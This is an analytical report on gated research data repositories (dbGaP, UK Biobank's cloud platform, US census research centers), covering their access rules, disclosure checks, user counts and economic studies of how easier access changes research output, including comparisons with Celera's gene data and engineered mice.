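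The rules make research with these models hard to check. A reader who doubts a published result cannot download the model and test it. Once the original team has closed its project, even an approved reader would have to get the same data and train a new model, which might behave differently. AMIA has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. One way would be to let a second team examine the original model on a hosted platform, without either team downloading it.

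### UK Biobank: an account on a platform

UK Biobank also began by sending researchers copies of its data. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants in March 2026 that this had been the only feasible method in 2012. He wrote that the cloud platform UK Biobank launched in 2021 could support most projects by 2024. UK Biobank now releases new data only on that platform, with a few exceptions that it assesses individually. Researchers with older downloads must delete them when their current projects end, and the last of those projects ends in early 2027. So for several years, some researchers worked on the platform while others still held copies.

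DNAnexus, a company that sells cloud software for genetics, runs the platform. The company's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the platform worked before the 2026 closure. An approved researcher created a workspace for her application, and the platform filled it with the data she was entitled to, which took between 20 minutes and a day. She could invite only collaborators named on the same application. A researcher with two approved applications could not copy files between them.

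Users paid for computing and for storing the files they generated. Prices depended on the machine, and users could choose to prioritize speed or cost. If the account ran out of money, DNAnexus could delete the workspace and any results in it. Under this arrangement, a group with a large university computer cannot use it, while a group without one can rent powerful machines by the job.

Researchers who opened their work through DNAnexus's general service could use only tools hosted in Amazon's London data region. The built-in genome viewer could not open the largest files, which combine variants from hundreds of thousands of participants.

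Researchers could not download whole-genome or exome sequences (the exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins). The access tier they had paid for determined whether they could take out other data. DNAnexus blocked some downloads but warned that its blocks were not comprehensive and that users were still responsible for obeying the contract. In March 2026, UK Biobank was still building an automated check on exports.

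Collins argued that keeping data on the platform gives researchers fewer chances to publish participants' records by accident. That is probably true for records that stay there, but the risk also depends on what users can export.

### The census centers: an inspection at the door

Economists who use a census center do all their analysis there. Nagaraj and colleagues (January 2026) describe physical enclaves as the only way to access the records. The check on output leaving the center covers code and log files as well as tables, because a line of code that excludes one firm by name, or a log that prints the largest value in a column, could also reveal confidential information.

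Suppose the economist is studying boatbuilders in one state and wants to take out the following table. The figures are invented.

| County | Firms | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 14 | $210 million |
| Brook | 2 | $50 million |
| Carr | 9 | $90 million |
| Whole state | 25 | $350 million |

A reviewer might first check how many firms each figure covers. The Brook figure, $50 million in sales, covers only two. If one of them sold $32 million, its owner can subtract that from the total and learn that the other sold $18 million, so the reviewer refuses to release the figure.

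Deleting the $50 million figure from the table does not solve the problem, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the figures for Ashby and Carr from the state total. The economist has to remove a second figure as well, or combine two counties.

The reviewer also needs to know whether one firm dominates a cell, because a competitor could then estimate that firm's sales from the total, even if the cell contains several others. Suppose the largest of Carr's nine firms made $80 million of the county's $90 million in sales. The owner of the second largest, which sold $4 million, can subtract that from the total and learn that the largest sold at most $86 million, which is within 8% of the true figure.

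Merging Brook and Carr helps with both problems. The combined cell covers 11 firms and $140 million in sales. The best-informed competitor is now the Brook firm that sold $32 million. Its owner can work out only that the leader sold at most $108 million, which is 35% more than the leader actually sold.

The last step is to compare the request with everything the economist has already taken out. If she later drops one firm from her sample and asks to release a new state total of $343 million, anyone with the earlier total of $350 million could subtract one from the other and learn that the missing firm sold $7 million.

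The merged table is safer to release, but it no longer helps an economist who wanted to compare Brook with Carr. An estimate based on thousands of firms, such as the average effect of a tax change on hiring, is much harder to trace back to any one firm, so the centers are better suited to producing such estimates than detailed local tables. Economists may also have to wait for review more than once during a project, because any table they add at a journal referee's request must be checked too.

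The Bureau has little freedom to relax the controls because the law requires it to protect the records. Nagaraj and colleagues note that researchers complain that the regime is too restrictive and may push economists to study other countries, where data are easier to get.

### Checking, sharing and exploring

A sceptical reader can try to rerun a published analysis of open data the same day, but needs approval first if the data is gated. Getting the same data is fairly easy with dbGaP, because authors must cite the exact version of each dataset and a second team can request that version. A team that wants to repeat a census study has to write its own proposal and explain how the work would benefit the Census Bureau.

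At UK Biobank, a second team has trouble matching the first team's sample person by person, because each participant gets a different identification number in every application. If the first team excluded 300 people with faulty scans, it can publish the rule it used, but other teams couldn't use a list of those people's numbers. Participants also withdraw over time, so a later team may have slightly fewer people to study. The different numbers protect participants by making it harder for two teams to combine records that UK Biobank approved for separate projects.

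Code is easier to share than data, and many journals require authors to publish their code. Readers without access to the data can then inspect the method but cannot run it on the original records. UK Biobank requires researchers to pass their code through a checking tool before publishing it, because some have published participants' data along with their code.

Derived data, such as measurements one team has already made from raw heart scans, can save other researchers months of work. UK Biobank collects this data centrally, and its platform has a setting for sending it to staff. dbGaP users may share derived data directly only with other approved users, unless NIH gives written permission or asks for the data to go into one of its repositories.

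Unplanned exploration is cheapest with a downloaded copy. Once a university has paid for a secure system, a dbGaP user can run more analyses within the approved project at little extra cost, whereas every run on a hosted platform adds to the bill. An economist can explore the approved records inside a census center, but she has to travel there, and she can show colleagues outside the project only results that have passed the review.

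A question that needs different data takes longer in every setting. A UK Biobank user who wanted extra types of data had to get a quote, pay, wait for the contract to be signed again and set up a new workspace. Someone using an open dataset could have checked whether the idea was worth pursuing before doing any of that.

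## How many researchers use the data, and who they are

UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers in April 2026, describes more than 22,000 as active, and had about 3,000 on its platform in a typical month of 2025. These figures differ because they cover different groups of people. Comparing repositories is harder still, because NIH counts requests for dbGaP data, while the best figures for the census centers are counts of published articles.

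The UK Biobank numbers below come from its *Report and Financial Statements* (2025), except the email count, which comes from its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). The dbGaP numbers come from NIH, and the census numbers come from Nagaraj and colleagues.

| Repository | Unit | Number | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | Lead researchers submitting requests | 1,123 a year | Two-year average, published February 2026 |
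| dbGaP | Data access requests | 4,430 a year | Two-year average, published February 2026 |
| UK Biobank | Researchers emailed | 28,582 | 23 April 2026 |
| UK Biobank | "Active" researchers | Over 22,000 | September 2025 |
| UK Biobank | Researchers trained to use the platform | 15,000 | September 2025 |
| UK Biobank | Platform users per month | 3,000 | September 2025 |
| UK Biobank | Projects to date | About 5,000 | September 2025 |
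| UK Biobank | Projects under way | About 3,800 | September 2025 |
| UK Biobank | Peer-reviewed papers | Over 18,000 | September 2025 |
| Census centers | Authors of economics articles using the data | 525 | 1991–2019 |
| Census centers | Economics articles using the data | 589 | 1991–2019 |

### Requests for dbGaP data

NIH's figures for dbGaP measure demand, because they include every request researchers submitted, whether or not the committee approved it. They count only the lead researcher, so a researcher with six trainees working on the same study counts as one person. A single project may also need several requests, so there are probably far fewer projects than requests.

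Demand appears to have dropped. NIH used to assume ten requests a year for each lead researcher and now assumes four. Its estimate of the time people spend on dbGaP forms, including the forms for depositing studies, fell from 158,776 hours a year to under 10,000. NIH attributes the decrease to fewer applicants as well as fewer requests.

A fall of that size is hard to believe. Going from ten requests to four would cut the hours by 60% if each form took as long as before. To account for the rest, the number of applicants would have had to fall by roughly 85%. Some of the change probably comes from how NIH made the earlier estimate. The current counts are averages of actual submissions, so they are a better guide to present use than to the trend.

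### Why UK Biobank's totals differ

SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that more than 20,000 researchers lost access in April 2026. That figure is probably rounded from UK Biobank's 22,000 active researchers.

UK Biobank has not defined the list of 28,582 people it emailed. The most likely explanation is that the list includes people who once registered but have no current project. According to Wikipedia's *UK Biobank*, 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries have registered since 2012, whereas UK Biobank's active researchers come from more than 60 countries. Both Wikipedia figures fit this explanation, though Wikipedia is a weak source.

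The word "active" is also imprecise. UK Biobank gives 22,000 as the number of researchers now using the data, but elsewhere as the total who have worked on projects to date. Both could be right only if almost everyone who has ever used the data still does.

As of September 2025, only about one in five of the researchers who had trained on the platform logged in each month. Others may have been writing up results or working with older downloads.

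Growth in the platform's user numbers is also a poor measure of growth in UK Biobank's overall use. The platform had just over 5,000 users in September 2023, according to DNAnexus, and UK Biobank had trained 15,000 researchers two years later. Between those dates, UK Biobank ended most downloads and made platform training compulsory, including for researchers on existing projects, so many of the new platform users were already UK Biobank users.

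### Finding census data in economics journals

Nagaraj and colleagues had to identify users of the census data through published articles. They began with articles by US-based researchers in 158 economics journals. They used software to search several publication databases for the phrases authors use to acknowledge confidential census data. Some authors leave out the acknowledgement, so the team also obtained a list of approved projects through a freedom-of-information request and matched them to articles by hand.

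They found that 589 of 91,570 articles (0.64%) used the data, with the share rising from 0.21% in 1991 to 1.27% in 2019. The share of authors who used the data was higher, at about 3%, because anyone with at least one census article in the 29 years counts as a user. The team's totals imply that 481 of the 525 users also published at least one article without the data, and that only 44 relied on the census centers for every article they published.

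The method probably undercounts use. It misses articles that lack the acknowledgement and that nobody could match to an approved project. It also excludes economists based abroad, and sociologists and health researchers who publish outside economics journals. Nor does it count economists who passed the background check and worked at a center but published nothing.

### Who gets in

Economists who publish with census data tend to be well established. Of the articles that use census data, 59% have an author who had already published in a leading journal, compared with 38% of other articles. This gap remains after Nagaraj and colleagues adjust for field, year, the number of co-authors and their seniority. The difference by department is smaller, with 42% of census articles and 35% of the others having an author from a top-ten economics department.

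Experienced economists are overrepresented among the data's users, but 58% of census articles have no author from a top-ten department, and 41% have no author with an earlier article in a leading journal. The team's description of use as "predominantly limited to established researchers from prestigious institutions" is therefore stronger than its figures support.

These percentages also describe articles, so junior users can be missed. An article that a doctoral student writes with a famous supervisor counts toward the 59%. But the student may have got access only because of the supervisor, and the figures cannot show how often that happens.

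Census authors came from 122 of the 342 institutions in the sample. Some concentration is inevitable, because large departments employ more economists and would supply more of any group of 525 people. Testing whether the centers favour certain universities would require comparing each department's share of census users with its share of economists who do similar work.

There is less evidence about who uses dbGaP. Under its eligibility rule, all 1,123 lead researchers should be senior, so the count leaves out any students and postdocs who work with the data under them. NIH says many requesters already have NIH funding. It also posts requesters' names and institutions on the dbGaP website, so an outside researcher could work out how use is spread across universities and countries.

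UK Biobank's users come from a wide range of institutions, around 1,500 of which had permission to download data before the 2024 restrictions, according to UK Biobank. The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* cites an earlier report that China accounted for one in five successful applications. Its share of researchers could be higher or lower because teams vary in size.

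UK Biobank reports that students have led around 800 of its projects at a reduced fee, or roughly one in six if the total is about 5,000. dbGaP would have listed the same projects under a supervisor's name, so its users would look more senior even if the same people were doing the work.

UK Biobank has also helped almost 800 early-career researchers and researchers from lower-income countries with application fees or computing costs. That is less than 4% of its active researchers. The total share from those groups may be higher, since others may have paid these costs themselves.

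By September 2025, UK Biobank had completed or was processing 22 applications for physical samples, 13 of them from industry. Sample projects are too few and too expensive to indicate what share of ordinary data users work for companies.

### Papers per project

UK Biobank's figures give an average of about 3.6 papers per project (18,000 divided by 5,000), but the typical project may produce fewer. If nine projects produced one paper each and a tenth project produced 27, the average would also be 3.6. The tenth project could easily belong to a large group with permission to explore many diseases.

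The average also includes projects that were still under way in September 2025, about three-quarters of all UK Biobank projects to date, and many of them will publish more. The paper count is also growing quickly. Wikipedia gives just over 9,000 as of November 2023, which would mean about half of all UK Biobank papers appeared in the following two years.

Some of the papers may come from people who never applied for access. UK Biobank researchers publish summary statistics, such as the strength of the link between each genetic variant and a disease, and anyone can download and reuse them. If UK Biobank's total includes papers based only on those files, 3.6 overstates what approved projects produced. Teams must report their papers to UK Biobank, and any they forget to report could make the ratio too low.

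The ratio is much lower at Vivli, a repository that gives approved researchers access to clinical trial data. It lists 646 publications and 1,054 approved requests, or about 0.6 publications per request. UK Biobank's ratio is about six times as high, but the two ratios are not a fair comparison of how productive the users are. A Vivli request covers about five trials on average and may be for a single reanalysis, while a UK Biobank project runs for three years and can cover many questions.

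The same problem would affect any ratio for dbGaP. If the diabetes researcher requests four datasets for one project and writes one paper, the ratio is one paper per project but a quarter of a paper per request. On a new renewal form, NIH asks researchers to mark which datasets each publication used, so it should eventually be able to calculate both ratios. For the census centers, Nagaraj and colleagues give the number of articles but not the number of approved projects.

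A high number of papers per project doesn't necessarily mean the gate is good. In the ten-project example, a stricter committee might approve only the team that writes 27 papers. Papers per project would rise from 3.6 to 27, but the total would fall from 36 to 27. The ratio excludes everyone the committee refused and everyone who never applied.

### Does the gate deter people, or do few need the data?

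The low uptake among economists could mean that the gate puts people off or that most of them have no use for the records.

If the gate deters economists, use should rise when access becomes easier, even if the data stay the same. Census centers opened gradually, which makes it possible to test this, and Nagaraj and colleagues report that economists near new centers used the data more. At least some of them must have had a suitable question before the center opened, or found one soon afterwards.

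Part of that increase could have come from economists who first learned about the data from the new center's staff or local users. In either case, low use before the center opened did not mean that nearby economists had no use for the data.

The fields of economics that use the data suggest that need matters too. Labor economics makes up 30% of the census articles, and applied microeconomics, which studies the behaviour of people and firms, makes up another 28%. Their combined share is more than double their share of other articles. Macroeconomics accounts for only 5% of census articles, compared with 11% of the rest, and econometric methods for 2%, compared with 9%. Someone developing a statistical method can often test it on public or simulated data.

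However, differences between fields explain only part of the low uptake. The two main fields account for about 342 census articles. Their share of other articles is less than half as large, so they account for at most about 26,400 of those. Census articles therefore make up at least 1.3% of articles in these fields, compared with 0.64% overall. Even if the two fields' share of census articles were three times their share of other articles, census articles would make up just under 2% of the articles in these fields.

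So the great majority of articles in the most suitable fields use other data. Many of their authors study other countries, run experiments or can answer their questions with public surveys. Others may have wanted the confidential records and settled for something easier to get, but readers can't tell the two groups apart from the published articles.

UK Biobank shows that a controlled-access repository can have many users. More than 22,000 researchers have used its data, although applicants have to pay and can wait months. International applications, especially from the United States, rose substantially in 2016–2017, when genetic data on participants became available. This suggests that researchers will accept the process for data they badly want.

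But UK Biobank began accepting exploratory projects at the same time, so some of the new applicants may have come for the genetic data and others because their projects had become eligible. Use of UK Biobank also depended on outreach. In 2019, senior figures from the Medical Research Council and Wellcome attended a meeting in Beijing meant to encourage Chinese researchers to use it.

All of Us, the American health program, gives researchers registered access without reviewing each project. According to NIH, it has had nearly 23,000 researchers, about as many as UK Biobank, which is older and does review each project. Lighter rules may have helped All of Us attract researchers, but so may its American funding and its diverse participants, 86% of whom come from groups historically underrepresented in medical research. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of how much project review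 matters.

Those researchers have produced just over 1,400 papers, compared with 18,000 from UK Biobank. Newer projects have had less time to publish, and easy registration may attract people who look at the data but never use it for research. Dropping project review could therefore raise the number of users much more than the amount of research.

Withdrawn requests could also help to show whether the process deters researchers or they don't need the data. At Vivli, researchers withdrew 865 of 2,233 requests, about three times as many as the 281 that Vivli lists as denied. Some may have lost patience or run out of funding. Others may have learned during the process that the trial never measured what they needed, and so avoided getting a dataset they couldn't use. Vivli could find out by asking people why they withdrew.

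Fees exclude some researchers whose projects would otherwise qualify for the data. Duniel Delgado Castillo of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, who studies how COVID-19 affects the brain, told UK Biobank that he could not have obtained the data for his doctorate without its financial support. UK Biobank chose which recipients to quote, so his case does not establish how common the problem is.

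There is fairly strong evidence that access restrictions at the census centers deter researchers, but nobody can tell from published articles how many. A survey of labor economists who have never applied would help. It should first establish whether they have ever had a question that needed the confidential records, and then cover what stopped them from applying, because people with no use for the data may still complain about the paperwork.

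## What access to census data does to economists' research

Nagaraj and Tranchero find that when a census center opens on a campus, the empirical economists there use confidential data more and publish more in leading journals. The September 2024 revision of their working paper follows economists across the United States over three decades.

### Before and after a center opens

Thirty-one centers opened between 1994 and 2019, the first of them in Boston. Berkeley got one in 1999, Michigan in 2002, Stanford in 2010 and Yale in 2015. Because the centers opened at different times, the study can compare economists who had one on campus with similar economists who did not.

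The sample covers 10,060 US-based economists from 1990 to 2019, with one record per person for each year between their first and last publication. All of them belonged to the American Economic Association and did mainly empirical work, based on a text classifier run on each person's first five articles. Including theorists would have diluted any effect, because they have little use for census records.

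An economist counts as treated from the year she first works at an institution with an operating center, but not if the center is at another university in the same city. In the sample, 928 economists gained a center when one opened where they worked, 615 gained one by moving, 532 had one throughout, and the remaining 7,985 never had one.

The main regression is

*y*(*i*, *j*, *t*) = *α* + *β* · Post(*j*, *t*) + *μ*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*) × *ω*(*j*) + *ε*(*i*, *j*, *t*).

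Here *y* is the output of economist *i* at university *j* in year *t*, such as the number of articles she published in leading journals. Post is 0 until she has a center at her institution and 1 afterwards, even if she later leaves. *μ* is a separate constant for each economist, which accounts for lasting differences in ability or work habits. The authors also sort universities into seven tiers by research ranking, and *δ* × *ω* gives each tier its own effect for each year, so that a general rise in output among the top departments isn't mistaken for an effect of the centers. *α* is a constant, and *ε* covers everything else.

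*β* is the average change that comes with a center. Suppose economists at one university published 0.15 leading-journal articles a year before their center opened and 0.19 afterwards. Over the same years, economists at similar universities without a center went from 0.15 to 0.167. The first group gained 0.04 and the second 0.017, so *β* would be the difference, 0.023.

### How much output rises

That invented example uses the study's actual estimate for leading journals. The authors count 19 such journals: the top five general journals, three other general journals and 11 leading field journals. The table gives the main estimates per economist per year, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

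| Outcome | Sample average | Gain with a center | 95% interval | Gain as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles using the confidential data | 0.005 | 0.0058 | 0.0031 to 0.0086 | 116% |
| Other articles that cite such work | 0.041 | 0.0107 | 0.0034 to 0.0180 | 26% |
| Articles in leading journals | 0.126 | 0.0230 | 0.0066 to 0.0394 | 18% |
| Articles weighted by citations over five years | 4.9 | 1.24 | 0.41 to 2.07 | 25% |
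| Articles cited in policy documents | 0.252 | 0.0362 | 0.0139 to 0.0585 | 14% |

An economist would need about 43 years with a center to publish one more article in a leading journal, but a department of 45 economists, the median for a host institution, would publish about one more a year. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 5% to 31% of the sample average.

The percentages may overstate growth on the host campuses. They are the gain as a share of the average for the whole sample, most of which never had a center, and hosts such as Berkeley and Stanford probably started above that average.

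Use of the data levels off three to five years after a center opens, and output in leading journals stays low for the first few years before it rises. This delay fits the pace of economics publishing, and an immediate jump in output would have been suspicious.

After the economists gained access to census data, policy documents cited their work more often. The economists had not turned to policy topics, since their titles and abstracts were no more likely to mention policy than before.

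### Economists who never used the data

Even if every additional article using census data appeared in a leading journal, these articles would account for only about a quarter of the increase in leading-journal publications. A center adds about 0.006 articles using census data per economist per year, compared with 0.023 articles in leading journals.

Nagaraj and Tranchero attribute much of the rest to spillovers, meaning effects on people who do not use the data themselves. To test this, they reran the regression without anyone who had ever published with the data. The gain in leading-journal articles fell only from 0.0230 to 0.0181 a year, and the gains in citations and policy citations fell by about a quarter. All three remained statistically significant, though the lower end of the confidence interval for leading-journal articles was now close to zero.

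The authors think this happens because a center makes nearby economists aware of research they could have read anyway. For example, the Berkeley center had been open for years before Chang-Tai Hsieh, then at Berkeley, learned how its data could help his research from a graduate student who was using them for her dissertation. He and Peter Klenow of Stanford then used the data to estimate how much manufacturing productivity China and India lose because capital and labor are tied up in less productive firms. Their 2009 article had more than 3,850 citations by the end of 2019. Hsieh used the data himself, but a colleague who only heard about the work could still have used its method.

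The non-users did change how they worked, writing more articles that mentioned quasi-experimental methods. These methods use natural comparisons, such as between a state where a law took effect and a neighbouring state where it didn't. The increase was 0.0063 articles a year, about 27% of the average. Mentions of administrative data, the records governments keep while running their programs, rose by 0.0033 a year, or roughly half. These counts exclude articles based on the census records but include other articles by census users, so they don't isolate people who never used the data.

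The evidence that economists changed topics is weaker. A center raised the chance of publishing on a topic typical of census research by 1.4 percentage points a year, and on other topics by 1.2 points. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so economists on host campuses may have published more on all topics.

If awareness drives the spillovers, they should be strongest among people who know the census research. The gains were concentrated among non-users who had cited that research and non-users with many colleagues who used the data. The citation result is hard to interpret because someone who writes more articles has more chances to cite a census study. The colleague result avoids that problem, though departments with many data users may have other advantages.

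The authors also tested two other explanations. Economists with a center did not acknowledge significantly more grant funding, and research teams in departments with a center were not significantly larger.

### Would the host campuses have improved anyway?

Universities competed for centers, so a department that was already improving might have been more likely to win one. The authors interviewed nine users and administrators about how sites were chosen. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for new centers, wanted to spread them around the country, and having a center nearby could count against an application. Stanford, some 40 miles away, got its center 11 years after Berkeley. Openings could also be delayed for years after the grant arrived, for reasons unrelated to research.

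But according to the interviews, a successful bid also usually needed a determined local advocate and many potential users. A university with both may have been investing in applied economics at the same time, which could also have affected its economists' research.

The authors therefore estimated the difference between the two groups separately for each year before and after a center opened. They found no gap emerging before the opening, as there would have been if host campuses had already been improving faster. This was true for both individual economists and whole universities. Host departments also did not grow, attract more star researchers or become more empirical after the opening, so the gains do not seem to come from productive people moving between universities.

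A flat trend before the center opened does not rule out another change at the same time, such as the arrival of a new dean who favoured applied work. The authors therefore changed the comparison group in several ways and left out people who might distort the result. The table shows how these changes affected the estimate for leading journals.

| Comparison or sample | Extra leading-journal articles a year | 95% interval |
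|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.0230 | 0.007 to 0.039 |
| Method designed for staggered openings | 0.0195 | −0.012 to 0.051 |
| Empirical economists against theorists on the same campus | 0.0445 | 0.027 to 0.062 |
| Fields that use the data against other empirical fields on the same campus | 0.0356 | 0.006 to 0.065 |
| Host against other universities that share the center | 0.0252 | 0.007 to 0.043 |
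| Leaving out people who applied for the center's grant | 0.0219 | 0.006 to 0.038 |
| Leaving out people who moved to a host | 0.0277 | 0.010 to 0.046 |
| Within 10 miles of a center, leaving out hosts | 0.0135 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Theorists only | −0.0013 | −0.029 to 0.027 |

The comparison between fields best addresses the possibility that a new dean caused the increase, since a dean's support for applied work in general should help development economists as much as labor economists. The neighbours within 10 miles also help because their output rose too, though they probably did little to bring the center to the area.

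Two of the checks are weaker than they look. The comparison with theorists gives the largest estimate, but it does not account for a separate nationwide trend among empirical economists, and empirical work was becoming more prominent throughout the period. Nagaraj and Tranchero describe the results for theorists alone as precise zeros, but the interval for leading journals is wide enough to include an effect as large as the main estimate.

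An ordinary regression can compare economists who get a center later with those who already have one, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time. The method for staggered openings corrects for this. Its estimate is close to the original, but the confidence interval includes zero, so the 18% gain in leading journals is plausible but not firmly established.

The citation result is more robust. It is significant in every comparison in the table except the one for theorists, where the authors expected no effect. The gain in policy citations is not significant in two of the comparisons, the one between fields and the one between universities that share a center. The increase in use of the data is the most robust result, and it appears in both approved projects and published articles.

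### Comparing papers by the same author

Nagaraj and colleagues compared articles that use the census data with the same authors' other articles. The census articles were 50% more likely to appear in one of the top five economics journals. An economist who placed 10% of her other articles in those journals, for example, would place about 15% of her census articles there. Census articles also drew 28% more citations than the same author's other articles in the same journal.

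This is weaker evidence that the data caused the difference, because an economist may save the long application for her best idea or bring in stronger co-authors for that project. In the study of openings, an economist counts as treated even if she never chooses a project or uses the data.

If economists save the data for their best ideas, easier access should bring in weaker projects and lower the average quality. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that the share of census articles in leading journals stayed roughly constant as the centers spread. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but the Census Bureau was also adding new datasets, which could have offset a decline.

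The same-author figures also leave out projects that failed. Economists who finish a census project are supposed to post a working paper with the Bureau, and by June 2020, 48.4% of those papers had been published. That is just below the 50–74% range that other researchers have estimated for one large series of economics working papers, so census projects may fail slightly more often.

Comparing published articles also leaves out the time each one took. Suppose an economist spends four years on one census article and could have written two ordinary ones instead. The census article may well be better than either, but the comparison doesn't show that she wrote one fewer article. The study of openings would show this, because it measures her total output each year.

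### What distance does

Use of the data drops by more than half over the first 50 miles from a center. The gain in articles published in leading journals also shrinks with distance, from 0.0230 a year for economists with a center on campus to 0.0146 for those with one in the same city. For all economists whose university belongs to a group that shares a center, the estimate is 0.0065, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

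Several administrators said an hour's commute was enough to deter applicants, and Klenow said he would probably not have started the work on China and India without a co-author at Berkeley. That co-author, Hsieh, could reach the center easily and supervised most of the data work.

Some economists pay research assistants to go to the center for them, after helping them through the background check. Researchers whose universities don't help to fund a center usually also pay a fee of $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Most data users based more than five miles from a center have outside funding. Distance therefore mainly excludes economists with small budgets, though the Bureau can't tell from how far away they are whether they can be trusted.

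Everyone in the study faced the same approval rules, so it measures the value of easier access under those rules but not the burden the rules impose. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show whether the current rules support or stifle research.

Other parts of the access process may also deter researchers. One interviewee wondered whether slightly better data justified the delay: "do I really wanna wait nine months?" Another thought it dangerous for a new assistant professor to rely on the centers for tenure, because the work takes so long. These are individual opinions and do not show how many articles were lost.

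Economists without a center could still travel to one or find a co-author who had access, as Klenow did, so the study doesn't quite compare access with no access. If the Bureau had shut out all outsiders, the loss would probably have been larger than the estimates.

In 2019 the Bureau began letting some approved researchers work remotely, and 83 projects had permission by mid-2021. Remote access excludes records from the tax authorities, including some of the most popular business databases. The change came too late to affect the study, but it could help separate the effect of distance from that of the other barriers, because remote users don't have to travel but still have to go through the approval process.

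#### The case for more centers

Opening more centers would also shorten researchers' journeys. Running one costs up to $185,000 a year. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that a mid-sized group of universities sharing a center publishes 3.14 more articles in leading journals for each $100,000 spent, compared with about 0.5 for the same amount in National Science Foundation grants.

The figure of 3.14 articles is optimistic. The paper's formula gives that figure if five partner universities each gain 0.025 articles per economist a year, which is more than the estimate for the host. If the partners each gain 0.0065, the estimate for universities that share a center, the formula gives about 1.4 articles, still well above the figure for grants. The calculation leaves out the privacy risk and the space that the host provides, but it also leaves out the benefits to other disciplines and to the Bureau.

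### Which questions economists choose

Better access could narrow research even as it improves individual papers. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2022), a preliminary version of the study, starts from the concern that convenient data lead economists to choose narrower and less important projects. Nagaraj and colleagues raise the related possibility that excellent administrative data could draw researchers toward questions those data can answer and away from collecting their own data.

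The study of center openings is evidence against the first concern, at least for the average economist on a host campus. Citations and leading-journal articles rose, when they should have fallen if a center had encouraged trivial work. Economists also showed no sign of sticking more closely to their old subjects. They were slightly more likely to publish on a topic new to them, though not significantly.

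The second concern is harder to dismiss. Mentions of survey data did not fall, but the estimate for experiments is too imprecise to rule out a large drop. The study also follows individual economists, who could each take up a new topic while the profession as a whole became narrower, if many of them moved to the same few datasets. Two business databases already account for nearly 30% of the economics articles written with the confidential records.

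Restricting access can also lead economists to use foreign records, and some interviewees said German and Dutch data were easier to work with. An economist testing a general theory about how firms grow may be able to use data on Dutch firms just as well, but studying American wages or an American tax requires American records. Difficult access is therefore most likely to reduce research about the United States.

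## Gated data compared with open data

None of the three repositories has an openly available copy of its records whose users could serve as a comparison. The census study does not provide one either, because every economist in it faced the same approval rules. The best evidence on open access comes from other research materials that became easier to get after years of restriction. Economists have studied three of these: human genes, genetically engineered mice and satellite images. Research involving each of them increased when access improved. However, the restrictions on these materials were mainly fees and contract terms, while dbGaP, UK Biobank and the census centers also vet people and projects.

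### Genes under Celera's contract

In 1998 a new company called Celera set out to sequence the human genome, which means reading the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. It competed with the Human Genome Project, a public effort that posted its sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Both published drafts in 2001. Celera's draft included genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, and Celera controlled access to those genes until the public project sequenced them too, in 2002 or 2003.

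Celera restricted access to its data less than dbGaP does. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them, and academics could publish what they found. Celera also sold the data to institutions, charging universities and nonprofits $7,500 to $15,000 per lab and drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

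Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked the 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of all known genes. Between 2001 and 2009, researchers published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

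Part of that gap existed before Celera imposed any terms. The public project had sequenced genes with known medical value early, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. After Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the shortfall was 20–30%.

She then compared each Celera gene with itself, before and after it became free:

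*y*(*g*, *t*) = *α* + *δ*(*g*) + *γ*(*t*) + *β* · Celera(*g*, *t*) + *ε*(*g*, *t*).

*y* is the number of papers on gene *g* in year *t*. The variable Celera is 1 while only the company Celera had sequenced the gene and 0 otherwise. *δ* accounts for lasting differences between genes, such as medical promise, and *γ* for changes that affected all genes in a given year, such as research funding. The constant *α* and the remainder *ε* are as in the census study. The estimate of *β* is −0.11 papers a year, or 45% of the average. The chance that a gene had a known link to a trait was also 8.3 percentage points lower under Celera's terms, or 22% of the average.

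The number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after its data became free and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had only been holding back finished work until the contract lapsed, the number would have jumped and then fallen.

Williams's cleanest test compares 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with 635 that it sequenced in 2003. The two groups had similar publication records beforehand, and their annual publication rates soon converged afterward. But in the later years of the data, scientists still knew of fewer links to traits for the 2003 group, although the gap was statistically significant in only some of those years. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of restriction.

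These estimates measure the loss to Celera genes, which may be larger than the loss to science. Suppose scientists would have written 10 papers on each of two genes, but the contract on one gene shifts one paper to the free gene. The restricted gene then has 9 papers and the free one 11, an apparent shortfall of 18%, although the total is still 20. Williams's estimates also cover academics and companies together, so they do not show how much of the loss came from commercial licensing, which neither dbGaP nor UK Biobank requires. Celera was also applying for patents on many of its genes, which may have kept some researchers away.

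### Engineered mice

Mice with altered genes are a standard tool for studying disease. Some of the most useful, called Cre-lox mice, came from the chemical company DuPont. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain that these mice let scientists switch a gene on in particular types of cell. DuPont's intellectual property allowed it to set terms for academics who used certain engineered mice. In the late 1990s, NIH signed agreements that limited those terms, which made the mice cheaper for them to use.

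*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared engineered mice covered by the agreements with others that were not. It linked each mouse to specific scientific papers and tracked the later research that built on those papers. According to Williams, an early version of the study found that citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 20–40% relative to citations to papers on the others.

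The agreements also brought in new researchers and led to work in more varied directions. In the working-paper version, this wider exploration drives the overall increase. A holder who vets applicants cannot easily serve people who have not yet thought of a use for the material. If the agreements had only helped existing users do more of the same work, a holder could have kept most of the benefit by serving those users well.

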